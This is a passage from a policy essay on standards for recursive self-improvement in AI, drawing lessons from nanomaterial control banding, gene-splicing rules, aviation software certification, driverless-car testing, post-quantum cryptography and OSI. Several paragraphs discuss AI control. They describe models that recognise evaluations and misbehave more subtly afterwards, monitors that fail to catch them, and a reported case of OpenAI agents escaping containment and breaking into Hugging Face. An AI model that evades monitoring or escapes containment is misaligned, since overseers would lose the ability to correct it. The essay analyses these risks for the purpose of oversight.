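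Perplexity is therefore a partial measure of capability. A laboratory could go from 0.80 to 0.75 by buying more chips or because an AI system had redesigned its training, and the score would not distinguish between the two. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, summed up the connection with RSI in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, saying that clever ideas make the number smaller and that models with smaller numbers are better at having clever ideas. RSI depends on how much better each model is at having ideas, but the score measures only the result of those ideas. Measuring the improvement in having them would take something like a swap test.

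This may not matter for a limit on capability. If models below some score are too hard to monitor, that is true whether people or AI designed them, and Pachocki intends the measure to work regardless of how automated development is. Governments or companies could then set a numerical limit before anyone had measured RSI, but they would still need reason to think that danger begins near that number.

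Those grounds are currently weak. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Mowshowitz adds that lower scores may not have caused the advance in mathematics, since almost everything about AI models has been improving at once.

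### What the proposal leaves open

OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit or a date for agreeing on one. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear, but it would be an obvious starting point for the limit. There might not be much time to agree, because at the 2026 rate a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in just over six. At the earlier rate, it would take roughly three years.

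The monitorability test is even less definite. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could mean a published method, a tool that works on one company's models, or a required detection rate. Testers could hide harmful actions in an agent's work and require the monitor to catch, say, 95% of them. But Pachocki expects more capable models to become better at recognising evaluations. A model might then misbehave obviously during the test and subtly afterwards, so the monitor's score could rise while people's ability to monitor the model fell.

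OpenAI also hasn't explained what should happen when perplexity and the other evaluations disagree. Suppose a new reasoning method made a model far better at research while its perplexity stayed above the limit. If results on the other evaluations could require OpenAI to stop, those evaluations would need their own thresholds, with all the difficulties of the existing ones. If they couldn't, the limit would miss the kind of progress that dominated from 2023 to 2025.

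It is also unclear who would take part. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic and companies that publish their models' weights would accept a shared cap. Cotra hopes other companies will publish their scores. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its scores or explain why perplexity is a poor metric, and says the company prefers to evaluate capabilities. He also suggests its silence may be innocent, because Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and securities law makes it risky to release such figures before 14 December.

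Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that can't be compared between companies, because the trend within each company matters most. A reporting standard could reasonably start this way, using each company's existing test. A shared limit needs much more, including a common test and someone to run it. OpenAI accepts that applying such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but it has not proposed who should exercise that judgment. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision.

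## How nanotechnology and gene splicing were handled before their risks were known

Gene splicing and nanotechnology, like AI, needed rules before anyone could measure their dangers. In the 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another without knowing whether this could create a new disease. By the 2000s, manufacturers were selling a growing range of nanomaterials, whose particles are so small that they can affect the body differently from larger pieces of the same substance. People wrote rules for both technologies before they had much evidence, and enough time has passed to see how those rules worked out.

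### ISO's provisional documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through committees of national standards bodies. When a subject is immature, a committee can publish something less than a full international standard:

| Document | Purpose | Votes needed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | To inform, without setting requirements | More than half | No fixed date |
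| Publicly available specification | To meet an urgent need | More than half | After three years, with a maximum life of six |
| Technical specification | To guide people while a subject is still developing | Two-thirds | After three years, with a recommended maximum of six |
| International standard | To settle a mature subject | Two-thirds, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | At least every five years, with no maximum |

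ISO also publishes agreements from workshops outside its committees, which need only the consensus of the people taking part.

A technical report on RSI could compare the ways companies measure it without choosing one. ISO also allows competing technical specifications, as long as they don't conflict with an existing international standard. A committee could therefore publish one method based on swap tests and another based on a capability index, then see which is practical for laboratories.

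### Nanotechnology

A nano-object has at least one dimension between about 1 and 100 nanometres, while a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. Ramos and Almeida (2023), in *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach*, note that nanomaterials can damage the lungs and that some carbon nanotubes have effects similar to those of asbestos. Limits on what workers may breathe mostly come from studies of larger particles. Toxicologists also can't test every nanomaterial, because one substance can come in many sizes, shapes and coatings.

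ISO set up a nanotechnology committee, TC 229, in 2005. Semiconductor Digest's *Update on ISO nanotechnology standards activities* reports that the committee's first meeting created three working groups. Canada led the group on terminology, Japan the one on measurement, and the United States the one on health, safety and the environment. Nanowerk (2006) reports that the committee had drafts on workplace safety and on terms for nanoparticles by December 2006. In 2008, ISO published the safety document as a technical report and the vocabulary as a technical specification, but neither set an exposure limit.

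### Control banding

ISO's *Nanotechnologies* (2014), a technical specification, describes control banding, a method employers can use when they don't know how toxic a material is. Pharmaceutical companies developed it for new chemicals with little or no toxicity data.

Normally, a safety specialist measures how much of a substance is in the air and compares it with a limit based on a dose-response curve, which relates the amount people breathe to the harm it does. Control banding needs neither the curve nor the limit. It relies on there being only a few ways to protect people from thousands of possible dusts.

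The assessor first puts the material in a hazard band, from A to E, using whatever is known about its toxicity, similar substances, and properties such as the shape of its particles. Where information is missing, the assessor makes a reasonable worst-case assumption. The next step is to choose an exposure band, from 1 to 4, based on how much material people handle and how easily it gets into the air. A matrix, which Ramos and Almeida reproduce, then gives the level of protection:

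| Suspected hazard | Exposure 1 (lowest) | Exposure 2 | Exposure 3 | Exposure 4 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no significant risk) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B (slight) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C (moderate) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D (serious) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E (severe) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Level 1 is ordinary room ventilation, level 2 is an extractor hood, and level 3 is a ventilated enclosure such as a fume cupboard. Level 4 is full containment, such as in a glove box, and level 5 adds specialist advice.

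Ramos and Almeida applied the method to a Portuguese textile company that treated fabric with two finishes containing nanomaterials. The antibacterial finish was harmful to breathe and could seriously damage the eyes, so they put it in hazard band C. Workers who opened the cans and weighed out the finish handled more than a litre of it, but the liquid was unlikely to form a spray, so their exposure was in band 2. Hazard band C and exposure band 2 give level 3, a ventilated enclosure. Workers had less contact with the finish while the machine applied it to the fabric, so their exposure was then in band 1, for which an extractor hood was enough.

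The other finish, a mosquito repellent, irritated the eyes but had no other listed health effects. Ramos and Almeida put it in band B, which required only ordinary ventilation. If they had moved it up one band to allow for unknown effects of the nanoparticles, the people weighing it out would have needed a ventilated enclosure. Assessors often face this choice. In *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles*, Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues note that ISO's method adds one or more bands when the hazard data come from the bulk material.

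The method also depends on what suppliers disclose. The safety data sheets for the two finishes did not explicitly mention nanomaterials, and one supplier kept part of its product's composition secret. The textile company gave its workers gloves, glasses and masks, but postponed the measures that needed more investment.

### Whether control banding worked

*Can Control Banding be Useful for the Safe Handling of Nanomaterials?*, by Eastlake, Zumwalde and Geraci, looked for evidence that control banding protects workers. Only two studies out of 235 records met the review's criteria. Across 32 tasks, they compared the results of one tool, the CB Nanotool, with the controls an industrial hygienist had recommended. The tool matched the hygienist's recommendations on 19 tasks, was stricter on nine and was more lenient on four.

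Agreement with an expert does not show that workers will stay healthy, especially when the expert may not know how toxic the material is either. Eastlake and colleagues concluded that control banding could be effective, but that there was too little evidence that it adequately protects workers in every workplace.

Dunn and colleagues tried eight tools, including ISO's, on six nanomaterials under the same working conditions. The results were generally at least as strict as the exposure limits researchers had proposed for those materials, which suggests that the tools are cautious. But several tools gave all six materials the strictest level, treating cellulose like carbon nanotubes. This may keep people safe, but it can make companies pay for containment they don't need.

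*A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials* (Sánchez Jiménez et al., 2016) found that four tools' classifications of hazards and exposures differed from one another and from experimental data. A company could therefore choose the tool with the least demanding requirements.

It is less clear how many companies use any of these methods. In a 2008 survey by Helland and colleagues, 26 of 40 German and Swiss companies that worked with nanomaterials said they did not assess the materials' risks. The survey predates ISO's specification, but a voluntary method still can't protect workers whose employers don't use it.

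The CB Nanotool scores an unknown property of a material at 75% of the maximum, so a company that lacks important data will usually have to contain the material. Learning more about it may save the company money. A similar rule would suit recursive self-improvement. A standard for AI laboratories could treat any figure a company withheld as a bad one, so that companies gained nothing by withholding it.

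ISO was slow to revise its specification. It published the first edition in January 2014 and, according to its records, marked it for revision in March 2021. The British standards body published the second edition on 28 February 2026 (BSI, *Nanotechnologies. Occupational risk management applied to engineered nanomaterials*, 2026). The provisional document had lasted twelve years, twice the recommended maximum. The main changes listed in the 2025 draft were to examples, web links and sources of hazard data. Following Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct therefore requires both a review date and someone to carry out the review.

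### How measurement improved

Measurement improved mainly through other work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006. *25 years of research and regulation* (Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, 2025) reports that the working party supervised tests of 11 types of nanomaterial. The OECD has since published new test guidelines for properties such as particle size and surface area, and adapted older ones for the effects of inhaling particles.

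Better instruments also allowed stricter limits. In 2010, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health proposed a limit for carbon nanotubes of 7 micrograms per cubic metre of air, because its method could not reliably measure less. By 2013 the method had improved, and the institute recommended a limit of 1 microgram instead. This limit was also based on what could be measured, and the institute thought workers might face some risk even below it.

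Twenty years of standards work have given people safer ways to work with nanoparticles, but scientists still don't agree on what to measure. They usually express a dose as mass, but the harm may depend more on the number of particles or their total surface area. Rasmussen and colleagues say there are no definitive conclusions on which measure is best.

### The dispute over the EU's definition

Scientists broadly agreed that the nanoscale runs from 1 to 100 nanometres, but governments found the term hard to use in law because most powders contain particles of many sizes. A law has to specify how many of a powder's particles must be that small.

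The European Commission's scientific advisers suggested in 2010 that a material should count as a nanomaterial if more than 0.15% of its particles were nanoscale. A Commission draft from the same year set the threshold at 1%, and the Commission's 2011 recommendation set it at 50%. The Commission planned to review the definition by December 2014 but did not finish until June 2022, when it kept the 50% threshold.

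The chemical industry had wanted the EU to measure a material's nanoscale share by weight instead of by number of particles. Suppose a powder has 60 round particles that are 50 nanometres across for every 40 that are 200 nanometres across. It is a nanomaterial under the EU's definition because 60% of its particles are nanoscale. But each larger particle weighs 64 times as much as a smaller one, so the nanoscale share by weight is only about 2%.

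Rasmussen and colleagues explain that a material with irregular particles can be a nanomaterial or not depending on which dimension of the particles a laboratory measures. Some definitions ignore clumps of particles, some count each clump as one particle, and the EU's counts every particle inside. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration decided early on not to define "nanomaterial".

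The definition also affected which products would carry a warning. In 2014, the European Parliament rejected a Commission definition for food labels, partly because it would have exempted additives already in use. Companies may likewise agree readily on what it means for AI to "lead" a research task while the figure is only reported, but argue much harder once it triggers an audit.

The EU adopted its 50% threshold well before there was an agreed international way to test for it, as the OECD did not publish its guideline on measuring the size of nanoparticles until 2022. In the meantime, regulators and companies had to use methods that could give different results. But the law gave governments a reason to develop better methods. Ramos and Almeida describe the Malta Initiative, which began in 2017 and brought together 18 European countries, researchers and companies to develop tests that would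 make such laws enforceable. The early threshold helped to produce measurement methods, but this took about a decade.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists moved much faster. In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to insert DNA from one organism into a bacterium, where it would multiply. The combined material is called recombinant DNA. Most researchers used *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that *E. coli* carrying dangerous genes might spread cancer.

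In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Nobody knew how dangerous these experiments were, but any biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was one of them. Scientists widely observed the voluntary pause.

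About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work continue, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments wait until better containment existed.

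### The 1976 guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biological research, modeled its June 1976 guidelines on these recommendations. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

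The guidelines matched these levels to guesses about how dangerous each experiment was. Putting random pieces of monkey DNA into *E. coli* required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Mouse DNA required P3 with EK2, and DNA from most plants required P2 with EK1. The rules were stricter for animals closely related to humans because their DNA was thought more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. Nobody had shown that monkey DNA in a bacterium was more dangerous than plant DNA.

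Some of the rules did contain numbers. To qualify as EK2, a strain had to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the special conditions of the laboratory. Laboratories could test whether a strain met this threshold for escape without knowing what harm the bacteria might do if they got out.

### How the evidence changed the rules

NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting DNA was very unlikely to turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into one that could cause an epidemic. In a direct test, NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

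The experiment could have shown that the fear was justified, but it didn't. It tested only one virus in one animal, so it couldn't rule out every danger, as critics said at the time. NIH lowered many of the containment levels in December 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from the guidelines.

The early rules made some research harder. In 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert was trying to clone the human insulin gene, which the rules allowed only in a P4 laboratory. The team took its work to Porton Down, a British military research site, where the attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists working with Genentech had already made human insulin in bacteria that summer. They had built the gene from chemicals, and the guidelines were more lenient about synthetic genes than about DNA from human cells. This distinction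 had therefore pushed researchers towards a different way of making the same product.

These burdens were modest compared with the advances that followed. The general pause lasted about seven months, and the strictest rules only a few years. Genetically engineered insulin reached American patients in 1982.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that by treating gene splicing as a technical problem of containment, scientists kept control of the subject and avoided wider questions about how governments and companies would use the technology.

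Leaving out weapons was a serious mistake. During the same years, the Soviet Union was building a large secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, which better containment in American universities could not prevent. Standards for RSI could have the same weakness if the companies doing the research decide which dangers the standards cover. A committee might write excellent rules for preventing accidents but ignore the harm a company or government could do with a system that worked as intended.

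The public also had little say until local politicians demanded it. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied the subject. The panel largely accepted the NIH guidelines and added some local requirements. Its members reached a reasonable decision within a few months, although none of them worked on recombinant DNA.

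### Why scientists complied

NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, which gave its guidelines on recombinant DNA research force without a new law. In 1974, few laboratories could do this research, most of their leaders knew one another, and scientists had to describe their methods to publish. There was almost no recombinant DNA industry yet. Congress was considering several bills in 1977, so researchers had good reason to show that they could follow rules without a law.

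Compliance still wasn't perfect. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before NIH had certified it. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to comply.

Only some of these conditions apply to AI. A small number of laboratories do the most advanced work, and many of their leaders know one another. But the laboratories pay for their own research, so no funding agency can make them comply. They also publish little about their methods and already have a great deal of money at stake.

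### Where the comparison with RSI fails

NIH could test the feared risks of gene splicing on a small scale because scientists could grow a few bacteria in a sealed room and feed them to mice. The risks of nanotechnology can be tested this way too, since a hygienist can sample the air in one workshop and a toxicologist can give rats a measured dose. Recursive self-improvement, however, depends on a whole AI laboratory, and nobody knows whether the result of a swap test on a small system would hold for a large one.

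AI is also harder to contain than the weakened bacteria used in gene splicing. The bacteria can't recognise a test or work out how to leave a laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face.

Control banding also requires controls that can be trusted, which AI doesn't yet have. People knew how to keep fine particles out of workers' lungs even though they didn't know how toxic nanoparticles were. ISO's experts relied on experience with welding fumes, soot-like powders and viruses. A committee could sort AI research into bands by how many agents take part and what they are allowed to change. But it would have much less reason to trust the controls in the top band, because no developer has demonstrated a convincing safety case for advanced AI, and chain-of-thought monitoring is getting less reliable.

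The EK2 rule is the part of this history that applies best to AI. A rule requiring monitors to catch a set share of planted harmful actions would be similar, because it would also limit escapes rather than harm. Laboratories could apply it without knowing how fast their research was speeding up, although it would be less useful if agents recognised the tests.

It would be harder to learn whether a limit on RSI itself was too strict. NIH relaxed its gene-splicing rules because it had run experiments that could have revealed a danger and found none. If nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment for RSI, a strict limit might stay in place long after it stopped being needed, or companies might persuade governments to relax it for competitive reasons, without evidence that this was safe.

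## Standards for software, driverless cars and encryption, where the risk cannot be tested directly

Aircraft makers have had software standards since 1982, even though they cannot show by testing that their software is safe enough. The worst failures should be too rare to turn up in any test. Driverless cars have a similar problem. Cryptographers have written standards to protect against quantum computers that could break widely used encryption, though nobody has built one yet.

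### Why testing can't show that software is safe enough

Any failure in an airliner's systems that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one way to derive this figure. Suppose 100 aircraft of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 different ways, and none of these failures should ever happen, each kind must have a rate below about one in a billion hours.

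In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give a very imprecise estimate.

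They also looked at two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

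The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, any two should fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. If two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce a single joint failure.

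An AI laboratory that used several models to check one another's research would have the same difficulty. Models with similar training may well miss the same things, and a long run without a shared mistake would be weak evidence against this.

### How DO-178C avoids the measurement

For software, aviation regulators accept a standard, DO-178C, instead of asking for a measured failure rate. RTCA, a body in which manufacturers and regulators work together, published it in 2011. The standard gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

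Instead, engineers judge the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, and a worse effect means more work for the developers. They must, for example, trace every requirement through to the code and tests. This resembles control banding for nanomaterials, with severity taking the place of toxicity. Rushby gives the number of objectives in the previous version, DO-178B:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
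|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | Higher | 28 |

The approach works internationally. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* tells manufacturers how to use DO-178C and says its guidance matches Europe's as far as practicable.

But it's hard to see how meeting the objectives produces the failure rates. Level A software should fail a hundred times less often than Level B software, yet DO-178B required only one more objective for Level A, and more checks by people outside the development team. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, summed up the thinking behind such standards as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

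There is some evidence that the extra effort achieves little. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a study of software certified to Level A or B. The researchers found no discernible difference between the levels in how many faults remained, and some faults were serious.

Rushby offers a possible explanation of how such a standard could work:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software has a dangerous flaw × chance that it fails if it has one

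Careful development reduces the probability that software has a flaw, and testing reduces the probability that a flaw, if present, causes a failure. Judging by past incidents, Rushby thought recent aircraft software might fail dangerously about once in ten million hours, or more often. At that rate, if testing brings the second probability below one in 1,000, the aircraft software standard DO-178B may leave about a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw. Neither figure is close to one in a billion, but together they support a stronger claim than either could alone.

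A laboratory could try to combine evidence about alignment with evidence about monitoring in the same way. The second number would be the chance that a misaligned model gets past the monitor, which is hard to estimate if the model behaves well during tests. Rushby suggests keeping monitors simple so that engineers can verify them thoroughly. A program that blocks every network connection not on a short list might be simple enough, but an AI model that reads another model's reasoning is not.

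When Rushby wrote, no passenger crash had been attributed to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what Boeing had specified, which fits Rushby's earlier observation that nearly all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements, not programming errors. Boeing had also rated an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. A company that rated the severity of its own RSI experiments could also rate it too low, and would have a commercial reason to do so.

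Nobody knows how much of aviation's good record is due to the standard. Rushby also credits experienced companies, thorough accident investigations and slow change, with 10 or 20 years between generations of aircraft. In *Explaining Software Certification*, he says it's worth knowing how and why certification works before extending it to other fields.

Software security is a less encouraging precedent. The National Research Council reports that Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release, but attackers kept finding weaknesses. The next version, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even before it was evaluated, because Microsoft had analysed likely attacks and used tools to find coding errors.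 The evaluators had concentrated on documents and security features, while attackers looked for any weakness they could exploit. An AI system trying to evade its controls would behave more like an attacker than like a faulty aircraft computer.

Regulators sometimes set requirements without estimating the probability of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of failures involving equipment such as escape slides. The FAA therefore requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment. A rule requiring every group of research agents to have a tested shutdown method would follow the same reasoning.

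### How far a driverless car would have to drive

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

If the true rate is R deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−Rn). For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than R, the distance must be long enough that cars with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

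e^(−Rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ R ≈ 3 ÷ R

Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

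If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would average about 55 deaths and cars that are 20% safer would average about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance.

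The calculation also assumes the cars stay the same during testing. If a company changes the software partway through, the miles already driven are weaker evidence about the new version. The problem would be much worse for an AI system that kept rewriting itself, because each version might be replaced before anyone had finished testing it.

In December 2025, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND's approach ignores what engineers know before a car reaches the road. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a fleet is half as deadly as human drivers and 10% sure that it is three times as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be more than 99% sure that it is half as deadly. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only about 94%. Good evidence from design and simulation can therefore greatly reduce the test driving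 needed, but anyone who overestimates that evidence will become too confident too soon.

### UL 4600 and the first large fleets

Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard for driverless cars published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, a company writes a safety case, as some people want AI developers to do for training runs. The company has to explain how its vehicle deals with a long list of hazards, such as failed sensors and unusual behaviour by people on the road, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The standard doesn't require a set number of test miles.

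The company must also choose indicators that would show whether its argument is wrong once the vehicles are in use. For instance, it might claim that a car will fail to notice a pedestrian no more than once in a million encounters. If the logs record ten such failures in a million encounters, the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. UL issued revised editions in 2022 and 2023.

Researchers later used data from fleets to answer some of the questions they couldn't answer by testing. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. Dividing 3 by the injury rate gives about 3.9 million miles, which a small fleet can cover fairly quickly. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found roughly 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had,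 though with a wide margin of error. At the average human rate, there would be fewer than one death over that distance, so the data couldn't show whether the taxis caused fewer deaths.

Outsiders have to treat such comparisons carefully. Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, warned in another post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, against comparing cars on low-risk roads with averages that include dangerous roads. He also pointed out that a good average can hide risks to particular people.

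Regulators of recursive self-improvement could look for a less serious event that happens often enough to count, like injuries in road safety. Agents escaping from test environments are an obvious candidate. But minor road injuries have much the same causes as fatal ones, whereas nobody knows whether a laboratory with few small escapes is also less likely to lose control of its research altogether.

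### Encryption standards for a machine that doesn't exist

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, and experts disagree about when anyone will. But a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so waiting until one is built to replace the encryption would put today's secrets at risk.

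The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses CAISI, asked for replacements in December 2016. Teams from around the world sent in 82 designs, and NIST accepted 69 into the first round. NIST defined the required strength by comparison with existing ciphers, so it didn't need to predict when a quantum computer would arrive. At the lowest level, breaking a design had to be at least as hard as searching every possible key of AES-128, a cipher people had studied for almost two decades.

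NIST then published the designs and invited everyone to attack them. In July 2022, it chose four for standards and kept four others for further study, including one called SIKE. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke SIKE. Their program, which relied on a theorem from 1997, recovered the key for the lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens, then at IBM, had shown how to break another candidate, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. Neither design was among the first three standards NIST published in August 2024.

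The attackers had good reasons to try, because breaking a well-known design makes a cryptographer's reputation, and a team that breaks a rival's design improves the chances of its own. The results were hard to dispute, since anyone could run the attack and see whether it recovered the key. The designs were supposed to be secure even when everybody knew how they worked, so publishing them revealed nothing that needed to stay secret.

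The failures did very little harm to users. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, but they combined it with ordinary encryption, so an attacker would have had to break both.

Years of failed attacks don't prove that an encryption method is secure. Cryptographers had studied the ideas behind SIKE for more than a decade before researchers broke it. NIST therefore approved methods based on different kinds of mathematics, and in 2025 it selected another as a backup for its main key-exchange method.

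AI companies could use the same approach for monitoring. One company would publish a method, and its rivals would try to get harmful actions past it. OpenAI and Anthropic made a start in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. A standards body could test a draft measure of RSI in a similar way, by paying teams to build a small system that improves quickly while scoring as if it were improving slowly. It could then drop any measure for which a team succeeded.

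Open testing of the kind used for ciphers is harder to apply to AI. Companies keep their most important models and methods secret, so rivals can't try to break them. Publishing a monitor also carries a risk that publishing a cipher doesn't, because a future model trained on the description might become better at avoiding the monitor.

### What happened to OSI

Early standards work can also be wasted. In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that would let any computer communicate with any other. It published the overall seven-layer design in 1984. Many governments backed OSI, and from 1990 US federal agencies had to ask for it when buying network equipment. But most users chose TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, and the US government dropped the requirement in 1995.

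People often tell this story as a warning against writing standards before a technology works, and there is some truth in that. OSI's committees agreed on long specifications that few people had tried out, and added options to satisfy different members. The internet's engineers preferred to test protocols first. By the early 1990s, their rules required at least two independent implementations to work together before a protocol could reach the later stages of approval.

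But OSI's loss to TCP/IP doesn't show that OSI failed because it was early, since TCP/IP was an early standard too. The US military adopted TCP/IP in the early 1980s, when few people outside research had used a network, and switched its ARPANET network to it on 1 January 1983. TCP/IP also had public research money and came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, while OSI's supporters had to reconcile telephone companies with computer makers, who wanted different kinds of network.

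Parts of OSI also proved useful. Engineers still describe networks in terms of its layers, and browsers check secure websites using certificates that follow X.509, a format from a related family of standards. OSI's terminology outlasted most of its detailed protocols, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to begin RSI standards with definitions.

David Clark, one of the internet's designers, thought the best time to write a standard was after the main burst of research but before companies had invested heavily, when few people had money at stake in a particular answer. There may never be such a time for recursive self-improvement, because companies are already investing heavily while the basic research is still going on.

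### What made early standards correctable

The early standards that turned out well were seldom right at first. They were easier to correct because people found out about failures, usually before too much depended on the standard. A cryptographer could publish a working attack, and accident investigators could recover flight recorders. With RSI, people would find out about only some failures in time. An agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves evidence, which people can use to improve a monitoring standard. But if a limit on the speed of self-improvement were slightly too high, there might be no sign of it until the process was hard to stop.

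Who can look for the failure also matters. Any cryptographer in the world could examine NIST's candidates, but METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic. Regulators of driverless cars have also depended on companies to be frank. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. About three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. The state could correct its mistake because it had the power to withdraw permission, a power that OpenAI's proposed standards would give no one.

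Users of a failed standard also need something to go back to. Google and Cloudflare still had ordinary encryption, and agencies that had planned to use OSI could buy TCP/IP. An AI laboratory can usually return to an older model and give more of the work back to people, but only if it keeps control of its new models and has enough staff who still understand the research. OpenAI has warned that people could lose oversight of research they no longer understand, and a laboratory might then be unable to go back.

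Some standards for recursive self-improvement could preserve a company's ability to work without its newest model. For example, a company could have to show once a year that its staff can continue a major project for a week without that model. Inspectors could check this without knowing how fast AI was improving itself, and little would be lost by dropping the exercise if it turned out to be useless.

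## Whether governments and standards bodies could agree in time

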